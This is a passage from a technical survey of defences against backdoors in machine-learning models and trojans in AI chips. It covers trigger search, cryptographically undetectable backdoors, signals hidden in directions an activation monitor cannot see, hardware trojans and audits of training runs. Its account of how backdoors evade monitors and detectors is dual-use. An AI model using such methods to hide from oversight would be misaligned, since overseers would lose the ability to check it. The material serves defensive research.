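Activation monitoring checks a model's internal values while it runs. *ServeGuard* (Dahlem and Vieira, 2026), a preprint from Red Hat, describes a basic limit of this method. Many monitors multiply the internal state $x$ by a fixed matrix $M$ and use only the result. If an attacker adds a signal $\delta$ with $M\delta = 0$, then $M(x+\delta) = Mx$, so the monitor can't detect the signal however strong it is, but another part of the network can still use it. For a monitor that uses one attention head's queries and keys in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, 640 of the 768 directions are undetectable to it. Benign fine-tuning also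 uses those directions, so Dahlem and Vieira couldn't separate backdoored add-ons from benign ones by measuring activity there.

Tests of the model file alone can miss a trojan in the chip or the compiled program, as they did with HAMLOCK. Customers should therefore test outputs on the same chip and compiled build they will deploy.

### The odds of finding a trigger by trying inputs

A customer could also simply try many possible triggers. Suppose the trigger is one of $2^b$ equally likely patterns, and each test tries one at random. The chance that $n$ tests include the right one is

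$$1-(1-2^{-b})^n \approx 1-e^{-n/2^b}$$

One million tests have about a 21% chance of finding a 22-bit trigger, and ten million have about a 91% chance. A billion tests a second since the beginning of the universe would have had less than one chance in $10^{60}$ of finding a 300-bit trigger.

These are the sizes of ImpNet's text and image triggers. A defender who knows the style of the text trigger is therefore certain to find it by testing all 4.8 million combinations, which would take 80 minutes at an assumed 1,000 texts a second. If the trigger works anywhere in a text, one long passage could test dozens of combinations at once.

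The search takes much longer when the defender knows less about the trigger's style. If the defender knows that the trigger is the spacing of some word, but there are 10,000 candidate words, the list has 48 billion entries. Testing them all at the same speed takes about 18 months, which is still feasible for a company with many machines. A defender who doesn't know the style has no list to test.

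The formula also assumes that exactly one pattern works and that the tester notices when it does. A sticker that works in many sizes and positions is easier to find than the formula predicts. A trigger that also depends on the date, or on the number of earlier inputs, might do nothing when the tester tries the right pattern. A payload that makes a model write slightly less secure code could activate without anyone noticing. The assumption that testers choose patterns at random matters less, because if the attacker chose the trigger at random, any $n$ different patterns have an $n/2^b$ chance of including it.

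### What the TrojAI programme found

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran the TrojAI programme to develop practical backdoor detectors. It began in 2020 and added work on removing backdoors in 2022. Competing teams submitted detectors, which evaluators ran on models the teams hadn't seen. The programme focused on finished models because many organisations get their models from others and can't see how they were trained.

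*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes trigger reconstruction as arguably the most successful method, especially on the larger models of the later rounds, though it needs a lot of computation. Weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models when the team had a set of reference models, but it became much less effective on large, complex models. The executive summary gives these findings without detection rates, so it doesn't show how large the difference was.

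Detectors also transferred poorly between fields. A method that worked on image classifiers often failed on language models until its developers did considerable work to adapt it. This is a problem for auditors, who may have no backdoored examples of the kind of model they are testing.

The teams also found "natural trojans", weaknesses that a model learns without an attacker. For example, if most training photographs of cows show grass, the model may treat grass as evidence of a cow. An outsider can sometimes exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trigger. So when a detector reconstructs a working trigger, it has found a real flaw, but this doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the model.

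False alarms matter even more if tampering is rare. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a planted backdoor, and a detector flags 90% of backdoored models and 5% of clean ones. Fewer than 2% of the models it flags would be backdoored.

Reese and colleagues are most pessimistic about large language models, for which they call traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible. The size of the search supports this view, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 possible ten-token triggers (about 166 bits). Attackers can also use an abstract concept or the course of a conversation as the trigger. A list of fixed phrases could not cover such triggers, but a tester might hit one by accident more easily because many different texts would activate it.

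### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that no efficient detector can find certain backdoors if standard cryptographic assumptions are true, so better detectors may not fully resolve TrojAI's difficulties.

Their definition compares two ways of producing a model. Honest training gives a model $h$. The attacker's procedure gives a model $\tilde h$ and a secret key, which the attacker can use to alter any input slightly and change the answer. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test $A$ satisfies

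$$\big|\Pr[A(h)=1]-\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]\big| \le \varepsilon(n)$$

where $A$ outputs 1 if it considers the model suspicious. The number $n$ sets the level of security, much like the length of a key, and $\varepsilon(n)$ shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in $n$. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than a polynomial in $n$. For black-box undetectability, the test can only submit inputs and see outputs. For white-box undetectability, it also receives the model's complete structure and weights.

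The black-box construction uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The attacker adds a signature checker to an existing model. The checker reads one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and it overrides the model's answer only if the signature is valid. A tester without the secret key would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor.

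The signature-based trigger avoids the weakness of ImpNet's text trigger, because knowing its style doesn't help anyone reproduce it. Even someone who reads the public key inside the model, or sees earlier triggered inputs, can't efficiently produce a new one. The construction works with any model and doesn't need the training data. But a person who examines the model's structure may find the part that checks signatures, so the proof of undetectability covers only black-box tests. Compression or noise could also damage the signature, although Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues note that error-correcting codes would make the trigger less fragile.

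The white-box result covers much simpler models. The main example, a network based on random Fourier features, has one hidden layer:

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sgn}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\right)$$

The numbers $g_i$ and $b_i$ are random and fixed, and training sets only the weights $w_i$. The attacker draws them from a slightly different distribution that hides a secret direction. Adding this secret to an input flips the sign of every cosine, and so flips the model's answer. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same problems being hard.

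A similar construction uses one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative. Its security relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a direction that has few non-zero entries and along which random-looking data vary unusually.

These white-box backdoors have practical weaknesses. Anyone who sees an input before and after the attacker alters it can subtract one from the other to get the key. The lattice-based version may not give the attacker an advantage. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) credits Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with pointing out that someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that fool the model at least as well.

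Later researchers have tried to cover more realistic models. Kalavasis and others used indistinguishability obfuscation, a technique that hides how a program works, to extend the white-box result to a wide range of networks. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, describe that technique as still impractical. Their own construction targets already-trained image classifiers and again relies on sparse PCA. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, also target modern classifiers. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, the evidence that this last attack resists several defences comes from experiments.

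### A result for deep networks

In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues proved a white-box result for networks with many layers. It requires three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies an input of $n$ numbers by an $m \times n$ matrix of random numbers from a bell curve. The matrix is much wider than it is tall, and training never changes it.
- The remaining layers can't shrink or stretch the differences between their inputs too much. Ordinary ReLU units violate this condition because they turn every negative value into zero, but "leaky" ReLU units can satisfy it.
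- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values.

The attacker picks a secret list $z$ of +1s and −1s and generates a first layer $A$ for which $Az$ is almost zero. Because $A(x+z)=Ax+Az$, the model gives almost the same output for $x$ and $x+z$. The attacker can therefore stop a change in the input from affecting the output when it should, but can't choose the output. If lattice problems are hard, nobody without $z$ can efficiently find two inputs whose outputs are nearly as close.

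"Statistically undetectable" means that even unlimited computing power doesn't help much in detecting the backdoor. Apart from constant and logarithmic factors, no test can flag backdoored models more often than clean ones by a margin greater than $\sqrt{m/n}$. This limit is weak unless $n$ is far larger than $m$. In a demonstration on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, the first layer had $m = 256$ and $n = 784$, so $\sqrt{m/n}$ is about 0.57.

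A simple test in the paper finds some evidence of the backdoor by adding up the squares of all the numbers in the first layer. The backdoor lowers the expected total by about $m$, or 256, but the total naturally varies with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2mn}$, or about 634. If half of all models were backdoored, a customer using this test on one model would be right about 58% of the time. An auditor with 100 models from a supplier who had backdoored either all of them or none would be right about 98% of the time.

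The theorem also guarantees the attacker very little at this size. The backdoor's strength is how many times closer the key holder can bring two outputs than anyone else can, so the key is useful if the strength is above 1. The guaranteed strength is at best of order $2^{n/m}/\sqrt{nm}$, which for the demonstration network is 8.4 divided by 448, or about 0.02, ignoring unknown constants.

The backdoors planted in the experiments were much stronger than the theorem guarantees. In single-layer tests with $n = 100$ and $m$ between 10 and 30, the key brought outputs within a billionth of each other, while three search algorithms got no closer than 0.03. But the proof of statistical undetectability doesn't extend to backdoors this strong. Bogdanov and colleagues consider it plausible that only inefficient tests would find them, but they haven't proved it.

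### Which suppliers could meet the conditions

The two white-box constructions with one hidden layer and the one for deep networks require the attacker to change only the random numbers in the first layer, not the data or the training algorithm. Whoever supplies a library's initialisation routine controls those numbers. GradLock showed that a malicious toolkit can exploit such control by storing private images in a network's starting weights. A compiler or runtime that handles initialisation could also tamper with them.

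This attack would be harder for a chip designer or the maker of a general random number generator, because their component would have to recognise which numbers will fill the first layer and arrange them to fit the layer's shape. But they could choose the secret before the model exists, so they wouldn't need a copy of the trained weights.

The developer's control over the network's design is the bigger obstacle. Large language models normally train their first layer, as DeepSeek did with V4, which would alter the planted numbers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues leave open whether their white-box backdoors could survive such training. So neither their white-box theorem nor the July 2026 result covers today's large language models.

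A developer who uses a fixed random layer can protect it with the seed commitment described earlier, which lets an auditor regenerate the layer exactly. The theorems don't rule this out, because they concern tests without such a reference. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the random numbers, or that several servers could generate them jointly so that only one server needs to be honest.

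The signature backdoor doesn't require control over training. A compiler author could add the signature checker to the finished program, much as ImpNet adds its branch. A chip designer would need a circuit to verify signatures, which would probably be far larger than HAMLOCK's few comparisons and easier for an inspector to notice. The circuit would also need access to the input before software altered it.

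### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A customer may be able to neutralise a backdoor without knowing whether it exists. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see.

Their method builds on work from the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo $n$, but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To find $x+y$, the user picks a random number $u$, uses the program to compute $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then uses it to add the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time ($0.85^3$). Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

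The same idea can protect a model. An attacker can corrupt the model's answer to one important input, but corrupting its answers to many typical inputs would lower the accuracy that the customer measures. The customer therefore queries the model on several inputs that each look like random ordinary data, and works out the wanted answer from the replies without querying the important input itself.

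The method guarantees that the result will be almost the same as one from a clean model, whether or not the supplied model had a backdoor, but not that every answer is correct. It makes no unverifiable assumptions about the supplied model, but it assumes that the true answers follow a particular kind of pattern. It can correct individual answers if the pattern is close to a linear or polynomial function, and it can rebuild a complete clean model for some yes-or-no functions, including shallow decision trees. Nobody has shown that recognising photographs or writing text fits any of these patterns, and Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary.

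The method needs only inputs and outputs, so in principle it could also neutralise a backdoor in a chip or a compiled program. However, it relies on the system behaving as it did when the customer measured its accuracy. A trojan that activates on a set date or after a set number of inputs could stay inactive during the measurement and then corrupt most answers. The customer would also need trusted hardware to combine the answers.

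Randomised smoothing, whose certificates Dahiya and colleagues falsified, is easier to apply to real models. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that averaging a model's answers to noisy copies of an input can stop a small change to that input from causing a large change in the answer. This reduces accuracy somewhat, and an attacker who knows the amount of noise can design a backdoor that uses a larger change. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues add that a malicious trainer can corrupt every answer in the region around a chosen input, in which case smoothing would give a stable but wrong answer. The two papers are consistent because the 2022 guarantee covers how much answers change between similar inputs, not whether they are right.

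Further training is also not guaranteed to remove a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show how to rewrite any network, with one extra layer, so that it computes the same function but every gradient is zero, which means gradient descent never changes it. A backdoor can therefore survive any amount of such training, but a customer who tried to fine-tune the model would see that neither the weights nor the loss changed. In TrojAI, removal methods reduced the threat, but Reese and colleagues consider removing a backdoor completely without harming normal performance an unsolved problem.

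A publisher can also rule out one type of backdoor in advance. Dahlem and Vieira do this for adapters, small add-ons that change the behaviour of a public language model. The publisher builds the adapter to take input only from the directions a declared monitor can measure, then proves this cryptographically while keeping part of the adapter secret. Making a proof took 6.4 to 48 seconds, and checking it took less than 0.35 seconds. On a model with 0.5 billion weights, the restricted adapters kept 98% to 99% of their usefulness.

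The proof doesn't rule out a backdoor in the directions the monitor observes, and it depends on the public model being trustworthy. It also applies to the adapter's file rather than the machine that runs it, so it would remain valid even if a chip altered the adapter's weights during use.

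## What inspecting the chip can reveal

A customer who suspects the chip rather than the model can have the hardware examined. Engineers can check the design before manufacture, test or measure the finished chip, or open it and photograph its layers.

| Check | What it compares | Reference needed | Destroys the chip? | Attackers it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design review and formal verification | The design with rules for what it must do | The source files and a sound specification | No | A rogue engineer, the vendor of a licensed block, the maker of a design tool |
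| Functional tests | The chip's outputs with the expected ones | Correct answers from a trusted simulation | No | Anyone whose trojan the test inputs activate |
| Power and timing measurements | Power use and signal delays with normal values | A trusted chip, or software trained on known examples | No | Mainly a foundry that added a fairly large circuit |
| Imaging | The chip's layers with the layout | An honest layout file or a trusted chip | Usually | A foundry, or someone who altered the layout on its way there |

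### Checking the design

A chip begins as source code in a hardware description language. Design tools translate the code into logic gates and then into a layout, the file that gives the foundry the shape and position of every transistor and wire. Reviewers can read the source code, and formal verification software can prove that the design always obeys a given rule. A useful rule would be that every weight reaching the arithmetic units equals the weight in memory. The trojan that Warnecke and colleagues put in the weight-loading circuit breaks this rule.

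A proof covers every possible input, including rare triggers that no tester would try, but it only shows that the design obeys the rules engineers thought to check. HAMLOCK's circuit changes the final scores and leaves the weights alone, so it would pass a check that the weights are unchanged. Engineers usually have to prove a large design in pieces, and a trojan could exploit a gap between the pieces.

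Similar software can check that the gate-level description matches the source code. This would expose a trojan added by a design tool, provided the checking software came from a different supplier. It would miss a trojan that the foundry adds later.

The buyer's main problem is that accelerator companies rarely show customers their source code. A company can use these checks to catch a dishonest employee or supplier, but they don't protect its customers from the company itself.

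### Testing and measuring the finished chip

After manufacture, engineers feed inputs to the chip and compare its outputs with those the design predicts. Many chips also contain a built-in self-test, a circuit that runs such a comparison automatically. These tests are meant to find manufacturing defects, which aren't designed to evade detection. A trojan with a rare trigger can pass these tests, as the FINN-Tro counter passed its simulation.

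Power and timing measurements can sometimes reveal a trojan that hasn't activated, because even an idle circuit uses some power and can slow nearby signals. Engineers usually compare the suspect chip with one known to be clean. In the slides for *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2013) raise the problem of where to get a clean chip. Engineers could measure several chips and then open them to confirm that they match the layout, but they would have to trust the layout and the imaging.

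Small trojans are also hard to measure. Variation between chips and measurement noise can mask a small enough trojan (Hou, He and colleagues, 2018, *R2D2*). According to *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015), these measurements can typically detect only trojans that make up at least 0.01% to 0.1% of the design. Warnecke and colleagues' trojan, at 0.24%, would be above that limit, and HAMLOCK, at no more than 0.1%, would be near or below it. Both trojans' figures come from small accelerators, and the same circuits would be a much smaller share of a data-centre GPU.

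Machine learning can detect trojans without a clean chip for comparison. A detector called HTnet learns from the power use of sample circuits with and without active trojans. *Evasive Hardware Trojan through Adversarial Power Trace* (Omidi, Khasawneh and Alouani, 2024) showed that an attacker can fool it by adding a small circuit that uses power in a misleading pattern. HTnet had detected six trojans in encryption circuits 92% to 100% of the time, but it detected none of them once this circuit was added.

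Omidi and colleagues simulated the attack on a manufactured chip and measured it on a real FPGA. In the chip version, they reduced the added circuit to a single transistor. The attacker has to know what kind of detector the defender uses and train a substitute for it, so the result is strong evidence against relying on HTnet alone. It is weaker evidence against comparing the chip with a clean one, because the disguise uses extra power. However, it uses at most 2 milliwatts, which would be very hard to notice in an accelerator that draws several hundred watts.

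The researchers also tested two defences. The first analysed the frequencies in the power signal, but an attacker who knew about it could still design a circuit to evade it. The second trained the detector on disguised trojans. This gave better protection but made the detector considerably less accurate on ordinary cases, and an attacker willing to use more power could still evade it. HTnet looks for trojans that are already active, so it wouldn't help with one that stays dormant during the test.

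### Comparing a chip with its layout

The best public evidence on imaging comes from a 2023 study by Endres Puschner and colleagues in Germany and Belgium. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, the team prepared four chips with chemicals and mechanical polishing, then took several thousand electron microscope images of their lowest layers. These layers contain standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each perform a simple logical operation. Software compared each cell in the images with its counterpart in the chip's layout.

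The four chips came from the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre process nodes, which are generations of manufacturing technology. A smaller number means smaller features. The researchers couldn't add trojans to finished chips, so one of them altered the layout files, and the others searched for the differences without knowing what or where they were.

The researchers found 37 of the 40 changes, and the three they missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip. The software also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, a rate Puschner called very good, according to Ruhr University Bochum.

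*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same images with a new method. Its comparison covers the 24 of the 40 changes in which one standard cell replaced another.

| Process node | Replaced cells | Found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Found in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 | 6 | 136 | 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | More than 5,000 |
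| 40 nm | 6 | 6 | 11 | 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 6 | 3 | 343 | 6 | 91 |

The overall rate of 37 out of 40 therefore hides a weak result at 28 nanometres, where the original method found only half of the replaced cells. The newer method found all 24. The paper claims fewer false alarms on three of the four chips, but its figures show fewer on only two. On the 65-nanometre chip, bright spots in the images interfered with the software's analysis.

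A skilled attacker might still evade imaging despite the perfect score, because Puschner and colleagues chose the replacement cells at random, whereas an attacker would choose cells that look alike. Dorschel and colleagues searched for such cells by comparing the positions of their vias, the vertical connections between a chip's layers, which appear as bright dots in the images. They averaged many images of each type of cell to remove noise.

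The 28-nanometre library had five pairs of cells with different functions but identical via patterns. The 90- and 40-nanometre libraries had one such pair each. The 65-nanometre library had none, although some of its pairs had nearly identical patterns. Most of the matching pairs consist of cells with opposite functions. For example, a buffer passes a signal on unchanged and an inverter reverses it, but the two can look the same from the back of the chip.

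To show what an attacker could do with these pairs, the researchers designed a trojan for Ibex, a small open-source processor. Swapping two cells in the 28-nanometre version, or three in the 65-nanometre version, made the processor treat every program as fully trusted. They didn't manufacture either version. Because the trojan is always active, a functional test that checks whether the processor denies ordinary programs access to protected memory would easily expose it. Dorschel and colleagues acknowledge that a version with a trigger would need many more changes.

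An honest designer can take the precaution of avoiding cells that look identical. The researchers told their design software not to use the nine cell types in the five identical 28-nanometre pairs, which increased the chip's area by only 0.013% and its power use by only 0.022%. An attacker could still insert those cells, but they would no longer resemble the cells they replaced. A customer can't apply this precaution to a chip that someone else has already designed.

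AI accelerators are harder to inspect than these test chips because they are much larger and use much smaller features. Dorschel and colleagues expect lookalike cells to become more common as features shrink, but they base this on four cell libraries, and only the 28-nanometre one was markedly worse. Size is the more certain problem, because at the 2023 study's rate of about one false alarm for every 3,000 cells, a chip with a billion cells would produce more than 300,000 false alarms for people to check.

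Even a perfect comparison shows only whether the foundry made what the layout describes. If a trojan entered the layout through the designer, a licensed block or a design tool, the chip will still match the file. Dorschel and colleagues acknowledge this limit by assuming that the finished design is honest. An auditor who suspected the designer would also have to trace the layout back to the source code and review that code.

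### Trojans that hide from the microscope or the tester

Becker and colleagues showed that a foundry could create a trojan without adding, removing or moving any part of a circuit. Manufacturers set how a transistor conducts by adding small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to the silicon. Changing the dopants can make a transistor give the same output whatever its input. The wiring and the outline of the transistor stay the same, so ordinary images of the chip look normal.

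Their main example was the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The altered generator's output depended on only 32 unpredictable bits, or about 4.3 billion possibilities. A computer testing a billion per second would try them all in under five seconds. If a developer seeded privacy noise from such a generator, someone who knew about the trojan might be able to guess the seed.

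The altered generator passed NIST's statistical test suite. It also passed the chip's built-in self-test, which reduces the generator's output to a short checksum and compares it with a stored value. Different outputs can have the same checksum, and the researchers found a modification whose checksum matched. They conclude that such self-tests are good at finding defects but not trojans.

A second trojan changed only how much power two gates in an encryption circuit used. The circuit still gave correct answers, so no test of its outputs could find the trojan, but its power use revealed the secret key to someone who knew what to measure.

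Later work has made dopant changes visible. Dorschel and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Sugawara and others that used an electron microscope to tell differently doped areas apart. They expect good images of a whole chip to be expensive and difficult to obtain, and *Two Countermeasures* calls the task extremely difficult for large modern designs. An inspector who already suspected a particular circuit, such as the random number generator, would have a much smaller area to examine.

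Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) argue in *A2* that dopant trojans can only modify existing circuits, so it is hard to give them a complicated trigger, and functional tests are more likely to set them off. Their own attack, also called A2, adds a circuit that a microscope could reveal but that ordinary tests are very unlikely to activate.

A2 has an analogue trigger that responds to a gradual build-up of electric charge. Each time a chosen wire switches, a little charge collects in a capacitor, then leaks away if the wire stops switching. Ordinary software rarely switches that wire, but an attacker's program can switch it often enough to fill the capacitor. The trojan then gives the program full control of the processor. Checks that model the chip as purely digital miss the trigger because they can't represent the build-up of charge.

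The team manufactured processors containing the A2 trojan. The attack worked on all ten chips tested, at six temperatures from −25°C to 100°C, and ordinary benchmark programs didn't trigger it. A2 took up less than 0.08% of the chip's area, while a digital circuit with the same function needed 91 cells. The processor measured 2.1 square millimetres. On an accelerator a few hundred times larger, the trojan would be far below the size that power measurements can typically detect.

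It also delayed signals on the wire it was attached to by about 1.2 picoseconds. The paper gives this as 0.33% of the processor's clock cycle, but the correct figure is 0.03%, so the delay would be even harder to measure than the paper implies.

R2D2, the defence by Hou and colleagues, looks for the unusual activity that A2 needs. A monitor on the chip counts how often selected signals switch and raises an alarm if one switches too often within a short period. In a simulation, their version of A2 needed about 180 switches to activate, and the monitor raised the alarm after 64. The team also manufactured a chip containing both the trojan and the monitor.

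However, the designer has to choose before manufacture which signals to monitor, so a foundry that can read the layout could attach the trojan to a different signal. It could also disable the monitor. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* attributes this weakness to any detection circuit that the untrusted foundry builds. R2D2 is therefore most useful if the foundry doesn't know which signals it monitors. Hou and colleagues let trusted software change the alarm threshold later, so an attacker can't read the threshold from the layout.

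### Which chips to open

Imaging usually destroys the chip, so an inspector can examine only a sample. If 1% of the chips in a delivery are altered, opening ten at random gives about a 10% chance of including at least one altered chip. A 95% chance requires opening about 300. If the whole delivery is altered, one chip is enough, provided the imaging method can reveal the trojan. If the trojan consists of cells that look like legitimate ones, opening more chips doesn't help, because the inspector would miss them on every chip.

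The calculation also holds only if the sample comes from the customer's own delivery. An attacker might send altered chips to one customer and clean ones to everyone else. Becker and colleagues list assembly and shipping among the stages at which someone could replace a chip with a modified copy. Inspecting chips from the open market, or samples that the supplier picked, would then reveal nothing about the targeted customer's machines. The customer should choose the sample after delivery without telling the supplier which chips it will open.

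Dorschel and colleagues describe two candidate methods that would avoid this problem by leaving the chip intact. X-ray tomography can image a chip in three dimensions, but at the required resolution it has so far needed a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator. Infrared light can pass through the back of a chip, but it gives less detailed images. Comparing outputs across many chips, as described earlier, might also identify one altered chip among clean ones.

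### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia had made less powerful to comply with US export rules. In a statement quoted in TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), the regulator referred to "serious security issues" and cited unnamed American AI experts as saying that Nvidia's chips have mature technology for location tracking and remote shutdown. The statement contains no technical evidence for this.

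The timing suggests that part of the allegation came from a proposed US law. *Chip AI H20 của Nvidia bị giám sát gắt gao*, an article on the Vietnamese technology site dientuungdung.vn, reports that Senator Tom Cotton and other US lawmakers had proposed the Chip Security Act in May, which would require advanced AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's supporters, said that many chips, including Nvidia's, already had the necessary technology. His claim is about what the hardware could support, which is much weaker than evidence of a hidden function in the H20.

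Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account with reported links to Chinese state television, went further, claiming that hardware backdoors could let someone shut the chip down remotely. According to dientuungdung.vn's *Nvidia phản bác cáo buộc bảo mật từ Trung Quốc*, Nvidia replied that its chips contain no backdoors. As these outlets report the exchange, neither side published design files, images of an opened chip or measurements. The regulator had asked Nvidia for supporting documents, but the reports don't describe what the regulator received.

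The accusation would be easier to prove than to disprove. The accusers could publish a procedure that shuts down or locates an H20 without its owner's permission, and independent laboratories could repeat it on chips they had bought themselves. One successful repetition would show that the function exists, although investigators would still have to work out whether it was a deliberate backdoor or an accidental flaw.

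Nvidia can't prove that the H20 has no backdoor just by showing that images of the chip match its layout. A match would show that the foundry didn't alter the design, but the accusation is against Nvidia, which designed the chip. Nvidia would have to let auditors trusted by both sides review the source code and firmware, trace the design through to the layout, and compare that layout with H20s picked at random from Chinese customers. The auditors would also have to review later firmware updates, because an update could add a shutdown function.

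A customer could reduce the risk without settling the dispute. A remote command would normally reach the chip through the server's network connection. Running the machines on an isolated network would block that route, and recording their traffic might reveal unexpected messages. Neither measure would stop a chip designed to fail on a set date.

Outsiders can learn something about a company's chips without any secret circuit, so tracking and backdoors need separate evidence. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports that the Israeli security firm Lava identified 32 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips on China Telecom's network in 2026. Lava found them through Nvidia's ordinary monitoring software, which data centres install themselves and sometimes leave open to outsiders without a password. It could not tell where the chips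 physically were. Tom's Hardware also reports that Nvidia had confirmed it was developing a location tool but had not released it.

The trade dispute now concerns other chips. President Trump allowed sales of the more powerful H200 to China in December 2025. The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026), a New York Times investigation, reports that Nvidia has sold only small amounts because Beijing has been slow to approve purchases. Security concerns may be one reason for the delay, but China also has its own chip industry to support.

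Some Chinese buyers with strong reasons to worry about backdoors still want Nvidia's products. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026) found that at least 23 of Nvidia's listed partners in China had won bids since 2022 to supply organisations that the US had blacklisted for their military ties. Some tenders asked for Nvidia chips by name, although the records don't show whether anyone delivered them. These buyers may doubt the backdoor allegation, or accept the risk because they need the computing power, so their behaviour is weak evidence about whether the H20 contains a backdoor.

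## Checking a training run by recomputing it on other hardware

A customer who can't rule out a trojan by inspecting a chip can check its computations instead. An auditor repeats part of the training on equipment from other suppliers and compares the resulting weights. This can expose tampering in a chip, a runtime or a data loader even if nobody knows how it works. The comparison is difficult because untampered chips of different makes rarely give identical results. Most research on such audits concerns a client who pays an untrusted company to train a model, but an honest developer who suspects a supplier can use the same methods.

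### Recording a run and repeating part of it

The audit has four stages:

1. Before training, the developer commits to the code, the settings, the starting weights, the numbered training examples and the random seeds by giving the auditor a hash of them.
2. During training, the developer saves checkpoints and records a hash of the training state after each step. Each record includes the hash of the previous one, so nobody can rewrite an early record without changing all the later ones.
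3. After training, the developer hands over the last hash. Only then does the auditor choose steps at random.
4. The auditor loads the state from before a chosen step, runs the step on trusted equipment and compares the result with the next recorded state.

To repeat a training step, an auditor needs more than a saved copy of the weights. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists the other requirements, including the optimiser's running totals of past gradients and the run's position in the data and in the random number sequence.

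The auditor also has to replay the altered step. If someone tampers with step 500, step 501 may be a correct calculation from the wrong weights, so checking step 501 alone would not reveal the tampering.

### Why honest chips disagree

As the compiler examples showed, a chip rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. A matrix multiplication contains many long sums, and a GPU splits each one among parallel units and combines the parts in an order that depends on its design. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes other reasons two machines can get different results. Some programs compute $a \times b + c$ with one rounding and others with two. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, while Nvidia's keep them by default. The same random seed can also produce different numbers on different chips.

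These differences grow because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained the same models on three types of Nvidia GPU with the same software, seed and data order, and the weights steadily diverged. Replaying one step from a recorded state avoids the accumulated drift but can still leave small differences. A hash can't show whether a difference is small, because changing a single bit changes the whole hash.

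Two chips of the same type can produce identical results. The healthy servers that Ma and colleagues used did so because the compiler fixed the order of every instruction. But a second chip of the same design may contain the same trojan, so the auditor needs one of a different design. The auditor then has to either make both chips round identically or accept small differences in their results.

### Proof-of-learning and rounding logs

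In 2021, Jia and others proposed an early method called proof-of-learning. The trainer saves intermediate weights, and a verifier repeats the parts of the run with the largest weight changes and checks that the results match the saved weights, allowing small differences.

According to Srivastava and colleagues, later researchers showed that a dishonest trainer can forge such a record by exploiting the allowance for rounding errors. Checking only the largest changes might also never select the steps AiSpy tampers with, because AiSpy keeps its altered gradients within the normal range.

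Srivastava and colleagues made training produce exactly the same results on different GPUs. The trainer computes in 64-bit precision and rounds to 32 bits after each layer. Rounding usually removes the tiny differences between GPUs, but not when their values fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded values near a boundary, and the auditor rounds them the same way when recomputing the run.

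This gave identical weights for every pair of the three GPU types. The researchers trained ResNet-50, an image network with 23 million weights, from scratch and fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 with 117 million weights. The ResNet-50 log took about 96 megabytes per step, so a full log of its 100-epoch run, about 78,000 steps, would take up roughly 7.5 terabytes. The auditor needed very little of the log, since it corrected only about 25 values per step.

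The logs also let a dishonest trainer influence the result somewhat, because the auditor follows the trainer's choices near a boundary. Srivastava and colleagues argue that these choices are too few to plant a specific backdoor. But 25 choices per step would come to almost two million over the ResNet-50 run, so their argument depends more on each choice having little effect.

### Making every chip round the same way

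*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) removed the need for logs with RepOps, a library that performs the additions within each sum in the same order on every chip. Different parts of a matrix multiplication can still run in parallel.

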